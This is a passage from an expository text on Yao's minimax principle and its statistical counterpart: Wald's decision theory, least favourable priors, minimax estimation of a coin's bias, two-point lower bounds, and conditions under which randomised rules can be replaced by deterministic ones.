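This example has only one case, and the driver knows everything about it. So the claim that deterministic methods suffice against a fixed distribution of cases also depends on the assumption about mixtures. Flipping coins in advance and listing the results doesn't help, because the driver can't tell the exits apart and so wouldn't know which entry to read.

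Piccione and Rubinstein call this absentmindedness, meaning that the decision maker can pass through two situations on the same journey without being able to tell them apart. They credit John Isbell with proving in 1957 that flipping coins along the way can beat every fixed plan only when the decision maker is absentminded. Conversely, whenever the decision maker is absentminded, some payoffs make coin flips strictly better. Isbell was thinking of an organisation whose agents act at different times on the same instructions, which is close to the ring of identical processors.

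The example is better known for a dispute about what the driver should think at an exit. A driver who planned always to continue might reason, on reaching an exit, that it is equally likely to be the first or the second. Leaving would then be worth 2 on average, so the driver might want to change the plan. Piccione and Rubinstein found this paradoxical, while Aumann, Hart and Perry argued in *The Absent-Minded Driver* that a careful analysis removes the inconsistency. The dispute doesn't affect the comparison between 1 and 4/3, since both are calculated before the journey.

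Game theorists usually rule out such cases by assuming perfect recall, which Harold Kuhn introduced in 1953. Players have perfect recall if they remember everything they knew at their earlier moves and every choice they made there. Kuhn's theorem, as stated in *Kuhn's Theorem for Games of the Extensive Form with Unawareness* (Foo and Schipper, 2025), is that a game has perfect recall if and only if coin flips during play can reproduce every mixture of fixed plans, meaning that they reach each point in the game with the same probability as the mixture does.

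Yao's inequality needs the opposite conversion, which turns coin flips made during a run into a mixture, and this works whenever there is no absentmindedness. Kuhn's direction matters for the equality, because the method must be able to carry out the best mixture. Suppose a method must output two bits but forgets the first before choosing the second. The opponent picks 0 or 1, and the method succeeds if both bits match that choice. A mixture that outputs 00 half the time and 11 half the time succeeds with probability 1/2 whatever the opponent picks. If the method has to flip a new coin for each bit, it can't guarantee a success probability above 1/4. Yao's inequality gives a correct lower bound of 1/2 on this method's failure probability, but the lowest failure probability the method can guarantee is 3/4. With perfect recall, it could reach 1/2 by choosing the first bit at random and copying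 it.

### Infinitely many methods and cases

Suppose a program must reserve memory for a file before it knows how long the file is. The loss is 1 if the file is longer than the reserved space and 0 otherwise, with no penalty for reserving too much. Both the reservation and the length can be any whole number. This is mathematically the same as the game of naming the larger integer, which the statistician Abraham Wald described in 1945.

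Holzman's *The minimax property in infinite two-person win-lose games* (2023) uses this game as the standard example of a game without a value. For any distribution of file lengths, a large enough reservation makes the probability that the file exceeds it as small as we like, so the lower value is 0. But for any random choice of reservation, a long enough file makes that probability as close to 1 as we like, so the upper value is 1. Yao's inequality still holds, because 0 ≤ 1, but its two sides are as far apart as they can be.

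Capping either the file length or the reservation would restore the equality. If no file can be longer than a million units, the program reserves a million and the value is 0. If the program can't reserve more than a million units but files can be longer, the value is 1.

When every loss is 0 or 1, the two values can differ only if the table of losses contains the larger-integer game. Hanneke, Livni and Moran (2021), in *Online Learning with Simple Predictors and a Combinatorial Characterization of Minimax*, proved that the two values are equal unless the table contains triangular patterns of unlimited size, like those in the larger-integer game. Holzman showed that the two values are equal for a table, and for every smaller table we get by deleting rows and columns, if and only if the original table doesn't contain the game. The two values can still be equal for a table that does contain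 it. For example, if we also allow a program that extends its memory as the file arrives, its loss is always 0, so both values are 0.

Another way to repair the game is to allow a wider class of probability distributions. Ordinary probabilities are countably additive, so the probability of all the integers together is the sum of their separate probabilities. A finitely additive distribution doesn't have to obey this rule for infinite sums, so it can give each integer probability 0 and all of them together probability 1. Suppose both sides use such a distribution. For any fixed reservation, only finitely many lengths fit, so the file is too long with probability 1, and averaging over lengths first gives a loss of 1. For any fixed length, only finitely many reservations are too small, so the file fits with probability 1, and averaging over reservations first gives a loss of 0.

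The proof of Yao's inequality depends on both orders of averaging giving the same number, so it fails here. *Solution of Wald's game using loadings and allowed strategies* (2011) proposes a rule for which strategies to allow that makes the game fair. *All Games Have Equilibria* (2026) instead accepts every consistent way of combining the two distributions, and finds an equilibrium for every payoff from a sure loss to a sure win. Finitely additive distributions therefore give the game solutions, but they don't determine its value without a further rule.

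Sion's theorem of 1958 keeps ordinary probabilities and gives conditions under which the two values are equal even when the sets are infinite. Let f(p, q) be the loss when the builder chooses p from a set P and the opponent chooses q from a set Q. Suppose that:

- P and Q are convex, and P is compact.
- For every fixed q, a blend of two choices of p never has a larger loss than the worse of the two, and the loss at a limit of choices is never above the limit of their losses.
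- For every fixed p, a blend of two choices of q never gives a smaller loss than the smaller of the two, and the loss at a limit of choices is never below the limit of their losses.

Then the minimum over p of the largest loss over q equals the largest value over q of the minimum loss over p. Here "largest" may mean a limit that no single q reaches. By symmetry, Q can be the compact set instead of P. The conditions on blends are called quasi-convexity and quasi-concavity, and those on limits semicontinuity.

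Roughly speaking, a set is compact if every infinite sequence of choices in it comes close to some member of the set again and again. The sequence of reservations 1, 2, 3 and so on does not, and the set of mixtures built from them isn't compact either, so the theorem doesn't cover Wald's game.

Compact strategy sets do not guarantee that the minimax theorem holds if the loss is discontinuous. In 1957 Sion and Philip Wolfe published a game in which each player picks a number between 0 and 1, and the payoff is −1, 0 or 1, depending on how far apart the numbers are and which is larger. One player can guarantee an expected payoff of only 1/3, while the other can hold it down only to 3/7.

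Many applications don't need Sion's theorem, because the equality holds whenever there are finitely many cases and the losses are bounded, however many methods there are. Holzman's proof includes this result for losses of 0 and 1. With ten cases, even infinitely many methods give at most 2¹⁰ = 1,024 different rows of losses, so we can drop the duplicates and apply von Neumann's theorem to the rest. For other bounded losses, we can round each loss to the nearest multiple of a small number ε. This again leaves finitely many different rows, so the rounded table has a value. Rounding changes the upper and lower values by at most ε/2 each, so the original upper and lower values differ by at most ε. Since ε can be as small as we like, they are equal.

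The best mixture may not exist, though. For example, if there is only one case and method i has loss 1/i on it, the value is 0 but no method or mixture achieves it. The minimum over mixtures in Yao's equality must then be replaced by an infimum. A hard distribution always exists when there are finitely many cases and the losses are bounded, because the set of distributions over the cases is compact.

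### Criteria that are not averages

All the proofs so far assume that a mixture's loss on a case is the weighted average of its members' losses. This holds for any expected loss, including the probability that a method errs or takes more than 100 steps, because each probability is the expected value of a loss that is 1 when the event happens and 0 when it doesn't. It fails for the median number of steps, for example.

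Suppose we know that a predictor will serve both hospitals from the first example, and we judge it by the larger of its two error rates. There is now only one case. Predictor A scores 0.8 and B scores 0.6, so the best deterministic score is 0.6, and Yao's inequality would imply that no randomised predictor does better. But using A a third of the time and B otherwise gives an error rate of 7/15 in both hospitals, which is therefore the mixture's score. This is lower than 2/3, the weighted average of A's and B's scores, because A and B do badly in different hospitals.

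We can repair this by letting an opponent choose the hospital. Each hospital is then a separate case, the loss is an average again, and the hard distribution gives the correct bound of 7/15. The same repair works for any criterion that is the largest of several averages. It doesn't work in this simple form for calibration, which requires, for example, that events forecast at 70% happen about 70% of the time.

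A mixture can also score worse than the average of its members. Turning an algorithm with advantage g into a reliable one takes about 1/g² runs, so g² seems a natural score. Suppose algorithm C has an advantage of 1 on the first of two cases and 0 on the second, and algorithm D has the reverse. A fifty-fifty mixture has an advantage of 1/2 on each case and so scores 1/4, and no mixture can guarantee more. But under any distribution over the two cases, C or D alone has an average score of at least 1/2. Yao's inequality still holds for this score, but the equality fails, because the best bound any distribution can prove is 1/2 and the real limit is 1/4.

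Ben-David and Blais point out that the squared advantage doesn't meet the conditions of their theorem on ratios of cost to score, so they scored forecasts instead. A mixture's expected forecast score is the average of its members' scores.

### Limits on computing

Von Neumann's theorem guarantees that a best mixture and a hard distribution exist, but not that anyone can store them, find them or use them in a reasonable time. Using a mixture takes no longer than running a single predictor, because you draw one and run it, but you need to store every predictor you might draw. If the inputs are 1,000 bits long, there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ cases, and the sampling bound of ln(m)/(2ε²) gives about 139,000 predictors for an error of 0.05. At a megabyte each, they take up 139 gigabytes. Finding the mixture is harder still, because repeated play requires finding the worst of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ cases in every round.

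If the rules limit program size, a mixture of allowed programs may therefore be too big to be allowed. As with the forgetful method, the equality may then fail, but the inequality still holds. Fixing the coins of a small randomised program gives a small deterministic one, so lower bounds remain valid.

The hard distribution has similar limits. There are about 2¹⁰⁰⁰ programs of up to 1,000 bits. By the sampling bound, a random draw from a list of about 139,000 inputs can force a loss within 0.05 of the game's value on all of them. This list is much longer than any of the programs. A program long enough to contain it could also contain the right answers, so a distribution that is hard for short programs can be easy for longer ones.

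Some distributions are hard for every algorithm at once, but they are impractical to sample. The universal distribution in algorithmic information theory gives a higher probability to strings that a short program can print. Ming Li and Paul Vitányi showed that, when inputs come from this distribution, every algorithm's average running time on inputs of a given length is within a constant factor of its worst-case time. A short program can find an algorithm's slowest input by trying every input of that length, so the slowest input has at least a fixed share of the probability, however long the inputs are. But no program can compute the probabilities exactly, and sampling means running randomly generated programs that may take arbitrarily long.

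Theorems about bounded computation take the size of the mixture into account. The best known is Russell Impagliazzo's hardcore lemma of 1995. It concerns circuits, which are networks of logic gates for inputs of a fixed length, and a circuit's size is its number of gates. Suppose every circuit of size at most s gets a yes-or-no function wrong on at least a fraction δ of all inputs. In the form that Ben-David and Blais quote, the lemma guarantees a distribution under which any circuit with an advantage of ε over guessing must have size at least of order ε²s. The distribution is also spread out, since it gives no input more than 1/δ times its probability under the uniform distribution. So if a function is slightly hard on average, small circuits can hardly do better than guessing on a fairly large part of its inputs.

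A proof from the minimax theorem, slightly weaker than the lemma, shows where the loss in size comes from:

1. Make a table with a row for each circuit of some smaller size s′ and a column for each set that contains a share δ of the inputs. The entry is the circuit's advantage on a random input from the set.
2. Suppose the claim is false, so that for every distribution over these sets, some small circuit has an advantage of at least ε. By von Neumann's theorem, a single mixture of small circuits then has an advantage of at least ε on every set.
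3. Take the set of inputs on which this mixture does worst. Its average advantage there is at least ε, so its advantage is at least ε on at least one input in the set and on every input outside it.
4. Draw k circuits from the mixture and let them vote. By Hoeffding's inequality, if k is more than about 1.39 × n/ε², where n is the length of the inputs in bits, some draw gives a majority that is right on all the inputs where the mixture's advantage is at least ε.
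5. The vote is then wrong on less than a share δ of the inputs, and its size is about k × s′. By assumption, no circuit of size s or less is that accurate, so s′ must be at least about s/k.

With 100-bit inputs and ε = 0.1, k is about 13,900, so this proof guarantees hardness only for circuits of size up to about s/13,900. More careful counting removes the factor of n and gives the lemma's ε²s. The loss in size comes from combining the mixture's members into one circuit.

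The lemma guarantees that the hard distribution exists, but it doesn't provide a quick way to sample from it, and the distribution may differ for each ε. Ben-David and Blais's theorem gives a single distribution that is hard at every level of advantage. They also prove a version for randomised circuits, with size in place of cost and a further loss of logarithmic factors. They prove similar results for circuits whose depth is logarithmic in the input length, and for shallow circuits built from threshold gates, which output 1 when enough of their inputs are 1.

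## Worst-case risk and Bayes risk in statistics

Statisticians were using von Neumann's theorem in much the same way almost thirty years before Yao. Wald (1950), in *Statistical Decision Functions*, treated every statistical problem as a game between an experimenter and nature. He had outlined his theory in 1939 and recognised its connection with game theory by 1945.

### Nature against the statistician

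One of Wald's examples is a factory inspector who must accept or reject a batch of goods. The inspector doesn't know what share of the batch is defective, and checking every unit would cost too much, so the inspector checks a random sample. A decision rule specifies what to do after each possible sample. Its risk is the expected loss from a wrong decision plus the cost of the sampling. The inspector chooses the rule, and we can imagine that nature chooses the share of defective units. The terms of the game then correspond to terms in statistics:

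| In the game | In statistics |
|---|---|
| Case | True value of the unknown quantity (the parameter) |
| Deterministic method | Deterministic decision rule |
| Mixture | Randomised decision rule |
| Distribution over cases | Prior |
| Best reply to a distribution | Bayes rule |
| Average loss of the best reply | Bayes risk |
| Hard distribution | Least favourable prior |

Wald saw one flaw in the analogy, which is that the experimenter wants the risk to be small, but "we can hardly say that Nature wishes to maximize" it. He still thought it "perhaps not unreasonable" for the experimenter to act as if Nature did, because the experimenter doesn't know Nature's choice.

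Wald's second reason for using game theory is stronger, because it doesn't require treating nature as an opponent. Call a set of rules complete if, for every rule outside the set, some rule inside it is at least as good for every parameter value and better for at least one. Wald used theorems about games to prove that, under fairly general conditions, the Bayes rules form a complete set. So even a statistician who rejects worst-case reasoning loses nothing by considering only Bayes rules.

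### Why a Bayes rule need not be random

A prior gives each possible parameter value a probability. The Bayes risk of a prior is the lowest average risk that any rule can have under it, and a Bayes rule achieves this risk. A least favourable prior has the highest possible Bayes risk.

We can build a Bayes rule one observation at a time. Given the data, Bayes' theorem turns the prior into new probabilities for the parameter values. We use these to calculate the expected loss of each decision and choose the one with the smallest. If two decisions tie, either will do. Choosing at random can't reduce the expected loss, because the expected loss of a mixture is an average of the expected losses of its decisions. Repeating this for every possible observation gives a deterministic rule whose Bayes risk is no higher than that of any randomised rule.

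We therefore need to consider only deterministic rules to find a prior's Bayes risk. By Yao's inequality, this Bayes risk is a lower bound on the minimax risk, the lowest worst-case risk that any rule can have. The lowest worst-case risk among deterministic rules can exceed the minimax risk, as it did for the hospitals, so it is not a lower bound.

Some statisticians minimise regret instead, which is the loss minus the smallest loss possible for the true parameter value. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) points out that, for any prior, the Bayes rules are the same for loss and for regret, because the amount subtracted doesn't depend on the rule. The minimax rule can still differ between the two. In the hospital example, the hard distribution gives the first hospital probability 5/9 under either criterion, but the best mixture uses A with probability 4/9 for regret and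 1/3 for loss.

### Estimating a coin's bias from four tosses

Suppose a coin lands heads with unknown probability θ. We toss it four times, count X heads and estimate θ. The loss is the squared error, (estimate − θ)².

The obvious estimate is X/4. It is right on average, so its risk is its variance, θ(1 − θ)/4. The risk is largest for a fair coin, at 1/16.

Hoff (2013), in *Minimax estimation*, lecture notes from Duke University, derives a better rule for the worst case. With four tosses it is (X + 1)/6, which pulls every estimate towards 1/2. Three heads give 4/6 instead of 3/4, for example. The variance of this rule is 4θ(1 − θ)/36. On average it misses θ by (1 − 2θ)/6, and the square of this also counts towards the risk. The total is

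[4θ(1 − θ) + (1 − 2θ)²]/36 = 1/36.

The terms in θ cancel, so the risk is 1/36 for every coin.

The rule is also a Bayes rule. Under squared error, the best estimate is the average of θ given the data. If all values of θ between 0 and 1 are equally likely beforehand, this average is (X + 1)/6.

The rule (X + 1)/6 is minimax because it is a Bayes rule for the uniform prior and its risk is 1/36 everywhere. The Bayes risk of that prior is therefore also 1/36, and by Yao's inequality no rule has a worst-case risk below it.

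So no rule has a worst-case risk below 1/36. The uniform prior is also least favourable, because (X + 1)/6 has an average risk of 1/36 under every prior, and so no prior has a Bayes risk above 1/36. The minimax rule here is deterministic, which fits a theorem in *Some Problems in Minimax Point Estimation* (Hodges and Lehmann, 1950) that deterministic estimates are enough whenever the loss is a convex function of the estimate, as squared error is.

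The proof works as long as the risk takes its largest value at every parameter value in the prior's support, even if it is lower elsewhere. Hoff gives the example of estimating the difference between the biases of two coins. If each coin is tossed eight times, giving X and Y heads respectively, the minimax estimate of the second bias minus the first is (Y − X)/10. Its risk is 1/25 when the two biases add up to 1 and lower otherwise. The estimate is a Bayes rule for a prior supported only on pairs that add up to 1, so it is minimax. The plain difference (Y − X)/8 has a worst-case risk of 1/16.

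The least favourable prior isn't unique. With four tosses, the Bayes rule depends only on the averages of θ, θ², θ³, θ⁴ and θ⁵ under the prior. A prior that puts probabilities 5/18, 8/18 and 5/18 on biases of about 0.113, 0.5 and 0.887 has the same five averages as the uniform prior. It therefore has the same Bayes rule and is also least favourable.

Hoff extends the result from coins to any measurements between 0 and 1. If S is the sum of four independent measurements, (S + 1)/6 estimates their true mean with a risk of at most 1/36. The lower bound still holds because coin tosses are one kind of measurement between 0 and 1.

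For n tosses of a coin with bias θ, of which X land heads, the minimax estimate of θ under squared error is (X + √n/2)/(n + √n), with a risk of 1/(4(1 + √n)²) for every θ. With 100 tosses, its worst-case risk is about 0.0021, against 0.0025 for X/100. But X/100 has the lower risk unless θ is between about 0.29 and 0.71, and at θ = 0.05 its risk is less than a quarter of the minimax rule's. The choice also depends on the loss. If we divide the squared error by θ(1 − θ), so that errors count for more when θ is near 0 or 1, X/n has constant risk and is minimax. The uniform prior is least favourable for this loss, whatever the number of tosses.

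With infinitely many parameter values, there may be no least favourable prior. Suppose we take four measurements from a normal distribution with variance 1 and an unknown mean that could be any number. The average of the measurements has a risk of 1/4 whatever the mean. A normal prior with variance τ² has a Bayes risk of 1/(4 + 1/τ²), which is 0.2 for τ² = 1 and about 0.2494 for τ² = 100. No prior has a Bayes risk of 1/4, but normal priors come as close to it as we like, so the average is minimax. Hodges and Lehmann, in *Some Applications of the Cramer-Rao Inequality*, called Wald's method "completely satisfactory" only where the minimax estimate is a Bayes rule for some prior, which the average is not. Duanmu, Roy and Schrittesser (2022), in *Statistical minimax theorems via nonstandard analysis*, proved that the highest Bayes risk equals the minimax risk in every statistical decision problem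 if priors may give events infinitely small probabilities.

### A fair coin or a two-headed one

Now suppose that a coin is either fair or has heads on both sides. We see one toss and must say which coin it is, and the risk is the probability of a wrong answer. There are four deterministic rules:

| Rule | Risk if the coin is fair | Risk if it is two-headed | Average risk if it is fair with probability 2/3 |
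|---|---|---|---|
| Always say "fair" | 0 | 1 | 1/3 |
| Always say "two-headed" | 1 | 0 | 2/3 |
| Say "two-headed" after heads, "fair" after tails | 1/2 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Say "fair" after heads, "two-headed" after tails | 1/2 | 1 | 2/3 |

The best deterministic worst-case risk is 1/2. A better, randomised rule says "fair" after tails, and after heads says "two-headed" with probability 2/3 and "fair" otherwise. If the coin is fair, the rule is wrong when the toss is heads and it says "two-headed", which happens with probability 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3. If the coin is two-headed, the rule is wrong when it says "fair", which also happens with probability 1/3.

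The last column of the table shows that no rule can do better. If the coin is fair with probability 2/3 and two-headed with probability 1/3, every deterministic rule has an average risk of at least 1/3. By Yao's inequality, every randomised rule then has a risk of at least 1/3 on at least one of the two coins. The prior (2/3, 1/3) is therefore least favourable, and the minimax risk is 1/3.

Under this prior, heads is equally likely to come from either coin, since 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3 × 1. Wald's solution for choosing between two distributions allows any chance mechanism to break such a tie. Every way of breaking the tie has the same average risk, but only the probability 2/3 gives the two coins equal risk.

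Equal risks alone do not prove that a rule is minimax. Ignoring the toss and guessing each coin with probability 1/2 gives a risk of 1/2 on both coins, but this isn't a Bayes rule for any prior. After tails, the coin must be fair, so guessing at random wastes information.

Randomising matters less as the data become more detailed. With k tosses, the best deterministic worst-case risk is 1/2ᵏ and the minimax risk is 1/(2ᵏ + 1). For five tosses these are 1/32 and 1/33. With continuous data, where no single observation has positive probability, the gap would vanish. Dvoretzky, Wald and Wolfowitz (1951) proved this for finitely many distributions and decisions in *Elimination of Randomization in Certain Statistical Decision Procedures and Zero-Sum Two-Person Games*.

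### Two-point lower bounds

The prior on the two coins is the simplest kind of hard distribution in statistics. Even if a parameter can take infinitely many values, we can pick two of them, give all the probability to those two, and get a lower bound for the whole problem. Let P₀(x) and P₁(x) be the probabilities of observing x under the two values, and let g be the prior probability of the first. The best rule picks the likelier value after each observation, so its average probability of error is

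the sum over x of the smaller of g × P₀(x) and (1 − g) × P₁(x).

For the fair and two-headed coins, the sum is 1/4 when g = 1/2, which is a valid but weak bound. It is 1/3 when g = 2/3. When there are only two possible values, the best choice of g always gives the exact minimax error.

*Super-Nash Performance* (2019) poses a similar problem, in which a coin lands heads with probability either 1/4 or 1/2 and we must say which after one toss. If a wrong answer has loss 1 and a right answer has loss 0, a prior that gives each coin probability 1/2 yields a lower bound of 3/8 on the worst-case risk. Giving the 1/4 coin probability 2/5 raises the bound to 2/5. This bound is exact, because a rule that always answers "1/2" after heads, and does so with probability 1/5 after tails, has risk 2/5 for either coin.

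We can get a lower bound on the risk of an estimate by using it to choose between the two values, picking the nearer one. If this choice is wrong, the estimate is off by at least half the distance between them. For example, suppose we toss a coin four times to estimate its bias, which is 1/4 or 3/4 with equal probability. Any rule for choosing between these values is wrong with probability at least 5/32, and a wrong choice means a squared error of at least 1/16. Every estimate therefore has a worst-case risk of at least 5/32 × 1/16, or about 0.0098.

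The true minimax risk is 1/36, or about 0.0278, which is almost three times this bound. Most of the gap comes from counting only errors that lead to a wrong choice. The exact Bayes risk of the same two-point prior is about 0.0247. The cruder calculation is popular because it needs only the overlap between two distributions, which is often easy to estimate when the exact Bayes risk isn't.

A two-point prior can also show that another prior is not least favourable. *When is statistical evidence strong enough?* (2026) studies when to adopt a policy of unknown effect on the basis of a hypothesis test. It shows by symmetry that some least favourable prior gives each effect the same probability as its opposite. It then uses a prior split evenly between the effects a and −a to rule out the prior that puts all its probability on zero effect.

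Limiting the opponent to two possibilities gives a weak bound when there are many separate things to learn. In the earlier example with ten points and ten labelled examples, random labels at all ten points gave an error of at least 0.17. With only two labellings, the best pair differs at one point and gives a bound of 0.017. If the two labellings differ at many points, the sample almost certainly reveals which is true, and if they differ at few, the new point rarely falls where they differ.

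## When one deterministic predictor keeps the guarantee

The minimax estimate of a coin's bias from four tosses was deterministic, but the minimax test between a fair coin and a two-headed one had to randomise. An estimate can be any number between 0 and 1, so instead of choosing at random between two estimates, we can report a number in between. We can't do this with a test, which has only two answers. A random choice between two answers can still have a deterministic equivalent if the data are detailed enough, and if they aren't, a majority vote keeps part of the guarantee.

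### Averaging the outputs

Suppose a mixture forecasts 0.2 or 0.8 with equal probability, and the outcome turns out to be 1. The squared loss is 0.64 or 0.04, which averages 0.34. A deterministic predictor that always forecasts the mean, 0.5, has a loss of 0.25. The difference of 0.09 is the variance of the mixture's forecast, and under squared error the difference always equals that variance.

A loss is convex if the loss of an average output is never more than the average loss of the individual outputs. For any convex loss, the mean forecast does at least as well as the mixture on every input and outcome, and therefore on every case, however many cases there are and however the data are distributed.

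The gain from averaging can be large. *Agnostic Learning by Imitating* (Casacuberta, Gopalan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which each input is a string of independent random signs (+1 or −1) and the label is the last sign. Each predictor in the mixture outputs a different one of the other signs, so it is wrong half the time and has an expected squared error of 2. The average of t such predictors has an error of 1 + 1/t, or 1.1 for ten predictors. This improvement comes only from removing noise, and the average is still no better than always forecasting 0, which has an error of 1.

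With absolute error, the forecasts 0.2 and 0.8 have losses of 0.8 and 0.2 when the outcome is 1. Their average loss is 0.5, which is also the loss of forecasting 0.5. Averaging the forecasts leaves the average loss unchanged because the loss is linear between them.

Right-or-wrong loss is different because the outputs are labels. A classifier that answers "spam" with probability 0.7 is wrong about a spam message 30% of the time, which equals the absolute error of predicting 0.7 when spam is coded as 1. A deterministic predictor could simply output 0.7 if a number were an acceptable answer. But a mail filter must either deliver the message or block it, with no option in between, as in Calder's example of the set {−1, 1}.

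Averaging can fail even when the outputs are numbers. A driver can pass a rock one metre to the left or one metre to the right, but the average of the two paths hits it. The average may also not be an allowed predictor. For example, the average of two short decision trees is usually not a short decision tree.

A loss can also stop being convex when people act on the forecast. Suppose a doctor treats a patient only if the forecast is at least 0.6, and the patient needs treatment. An equal mixture of 0.2 and 0.8 leads to treatment half the time, but the mean forecast of 0.5 never does. Casacuberta and colleagues output the average for a single convex loss, but keep the randomness when one forecast must serve many users with different losses.

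### Splitting continuous data

An atom is a single observation that has positive probability. In the one-toss test, heads is an atom, with probability 1/2 for the fair coin and 1 for the two-headed one. A deterministic rule must give the same answer every time it sees heads, while the minimax rule answers "two-headed" with probability 2/3.

Now suppose that someone also records the moment of the toss, as a fraction u of a second since the clock last ticked. Whichever coin it is, u is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. A deterministic predictor can then answer "fair" after tails, "two-headed" after heads if u is below 2/3, and "fair" after heads otherwise. For either coin, it gives each answer as often as the randomised predictor does, so it has the same minimax risk of 1/3.

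The measurement gives no information about the coin and only splits the heads into two parts. The randomness has moved from the rule into the data, so the guarantee fails if an opponent controls the measurement. A cheat who knows the rule can always toss a two-headed coin at u = 0.9, and the rule will always output "fair".

Dvoretzky and colleagues proved that when the data are already continuous, a deterministic rule can match a randomised one without an added irrelevant measurement. Their result assumes that there are finitely many populations and decisions, and that no population has an atom. Under these conditions, for every randomised rule there is a deterministic rule with exactly the same risk on every population. In particular, if some randomised rule is minimax, so is some deterministic one.

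The proof relies on Lyapunov's convexity theorem of 1940. Given finitely many distributions without atoms, each set of observations has a list of probabilities, one for each distribution. By the theorem, the lists for all possible sets form a closed convex collection. This collection contains (0, …, 0), the list for the empty set, and (1, …, 1), the list for the set of all observations. It therefore also contains (c, …, c) for any c between 0 and 1, so some set has probability exactly c under every distribution.

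For example, suppose that u is uniform between 0 and 1 in one population and has density 2u on the same interval in another. The interval from 1/6 to 5/6 has length 2/3, so its probability is 2/3 in the first population. In the second, its probability is (5/6)² − (1/6)² = 24/36, which is also 2/3.

Dvoretzky, Wald and Wolfowitz (1951), in *Relations Among Certain Ranges of Vector Measures*, give the full argument, which runs as follows:

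1. For each population and each decision, work out how much any region of observations would add to the risk if the rule took that decision throughout the region. This gives finitely many measures of a region's size, none with atoms, and Lyapunov's theorem applies to them as it does to probabilities.
2. Suppose that throughout some region the rule takes decision 1 with probability 2/3 and decision 2 with probability 1/3. Some part of the region has exactly two thirds of its size by every measure. Take decision 1 on that part and decision 2 on the rest, and every contribution to the risk stays the same. If there are more decisions, cut off one part at a time.
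3. If the rule's probabilities take only finitely many different values, divide the observations into regions where the probabilities are constant and repeat step 2 in each.
4. For any other rule, list its contributions to the risk, one for each pairing of a decision with a measure. The lists of all randomised rules form a compact convex set. A rule that really randomises can't be at a corner of this set, because we can shift a little probability from one decision to another, or the other way, and the original lies halfway between the two results. The corners therefore belong to deterministic rules. Every point of the set is a weighted average of finitely many corners, so some rule of the kind in step 3 has the same list.

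Step 4 also works when the data have atoms. Applied to the risks alone, it shows that with ten populations, any randomised rule has the same ten risks as a mixture of at most eleven deterministic rules. Even with atoms, some deterministic rule achieves the lowest worst-case risk possible for deterministic rules, though in the two-coin test that risk is 1/2, compared with 1/3 for the best randomised rule.

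Dvoretzky and colleagues add that the deterministic rule can be chosen to take only decisions that the randomised rule might have taken from the same results. If the randomised rule never approves a drug after certain results, the deterministic rule doesn't either. But the theorem only proves that suitable regions exist. Finding them requires knowing all the populations' distributions, and they may be complicated.

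### Infinitely many populations

The theorem can fail for infinitely many populations, as Dvoretzky and colleagues showed with counterexamples. In a simple counterexample, the inputs are numbers between 0 and 1. For every set S of positive length there are two populations with inputs spread evenly over S, one with all labels 0 and the other with all labels 1. No population has an atom. Predicting each label with a coin flip has risk 1/2 on every population. A deterministic predictor gives the same answer throughout some set of positive length, and one of the two populations on that set has the opposite label, so the predictor's risk on that population is 1.

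The result still holds approximately if every possible distribution is close to one of finitely many. Suppose the data are one normal measurement with variance 1 and an unknown mean between 0 and 1, and there are two decisions. Applied to the 21 means 0, 0.05, 0.1 and so on up to 1, the theorem gives a deterministic rule that takes each decision with exactly the same probability as the randomised one at those means. Every other mean between 0 and 1 is within 0.025 of one of them, and moving the mean that far changes the probability of any event by less than 0.01. The two rules' decision probabilities therefore differ by less than 0.02 at every mean between 0 and 1.

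An irrelevant measurement such as u can replace the predictor's own randomness even with infinitely many populations, provided it has the same distribution in all of them and is independent of the other data. In the counterexample, answering 1 when u is below 1/2 would have risk 1/2 on every population. So "continuous data" can mean two different conditions. Data without atoms are enough for finitely many populations, while the stronger condition, a separate source of randomness in the data, is enough for any number.

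Later work relaxed the other conditions. Dvoretzky and colleagues had already extended the theorem to compact sets of decisions and to problems where the statistician also chooses when to stop sampling. Edwards extended it to countably many decisions in *On a Theorem of Dvoretsky, Wald, and Wolfowitz Concerning Liapounov Measures*. *On the dvoretzky-wald-wolfowitz theorem on nonrandomized statistical decisions* (2006) proves it for essentially any set of decisions and any measurable loss.

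Wang and Zhang (2010), in *Purification, Saturation and the Exact Law of Large Numbers*, replace a randomised predictor with a deterministic one while preserving the averages of countably many payoff functions at once. This covers countably many populations that have densities with respect to a common distribution. The result requires a "saturated" probability space, in which no countable list of events generates all the others, even within a small part of the space. The ordinary interval from 0 to 1 is not saturated, and the guarantee can fail there with only countably many populations. In the counterexample, S need only range over the intervals with rational endpoints, because every deterministic predictor is almost constant on some short interval.

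### Many inputs, none of them heavy

When there are finitely many possible inputs, at least one of them is an atom. If each input has very little probability, flipping the coin once for each input and reusing the recorded result whenever that input comes up works almost as well as the theorem. Noarov and Roth (2026) observe in *Optimal Deterministic Multicalibration and Omniprediction* that if a large sample never contains the same input twice, nobody can tell whether the coins were flipped in advance.

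Suppose there are 1,000 inputs, each with probability 1/1,000 in each of ten populations that differ only in their labels. Once the coins are fixed, the predictor's risk on a population is a sum of 1,000 independent terms, one for each input, and each term lies between 0 and 0.001. The expected value of the sum is the randomised predictor's risk. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that the sum exceeds its expected value by more than ε is at most

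exp(−2ε² / (1,000 × 0.001²)).

For ε = 0.05 this is e⁻⁵, or about 0.0067, and the same bound holds for an equally large error in the other direction. With ten populations and two directions, the probability that any risk moves by more than 0.05 is at most 20 × 0.0067, which is less than 0.14. So fixing the coins gives a deterministic predictor whose ten risks are all within 0.05 of the original risks at least 86% of the time, which means at least one such predictor exists. Only increases in risk matter for the worst-case guarantee, so the bound on the failure probability halves to less than 0.07.

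If the inputs have unequal probabilities, the sum of the squared probabilities replaces 1,000 × 0.001² in the formula. One divided by this sum is the effective number of inputs. With m populations, a good deterministic predictor exists if each population has an effective number above ln(m)/(2ε²), which is about 461 for ten populations and a tolerance of 0.05. Lipton and Young's bound on the number of predictors in a near-optimal mixture has the same formula, because both proofs average that many independent draws.

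Blanc (2026) states in *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* that if no input has probability above p, fixing the coins adds error of order at most √(p × ln(1/δ)), except with probability δ. Each input must have low probability within every population separately. In the example from Larsen and colleagues, each population consists of one input, so Hoeffding's inequality gives no guarantee, however many inputs there are in total.

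Blanc avoids storing a long table of coin flips by computing them from a short random seed, using a function whose values at any few inputs are independent. This is enough for a bound of the same kind. *Metric-Fair Classifier Derandomization* (2022) assigns inputs to buckets with a hash function. The variance this adds depends mainly on the share of inputs in the largest bucket, so it is small when the inputs spread evenly.

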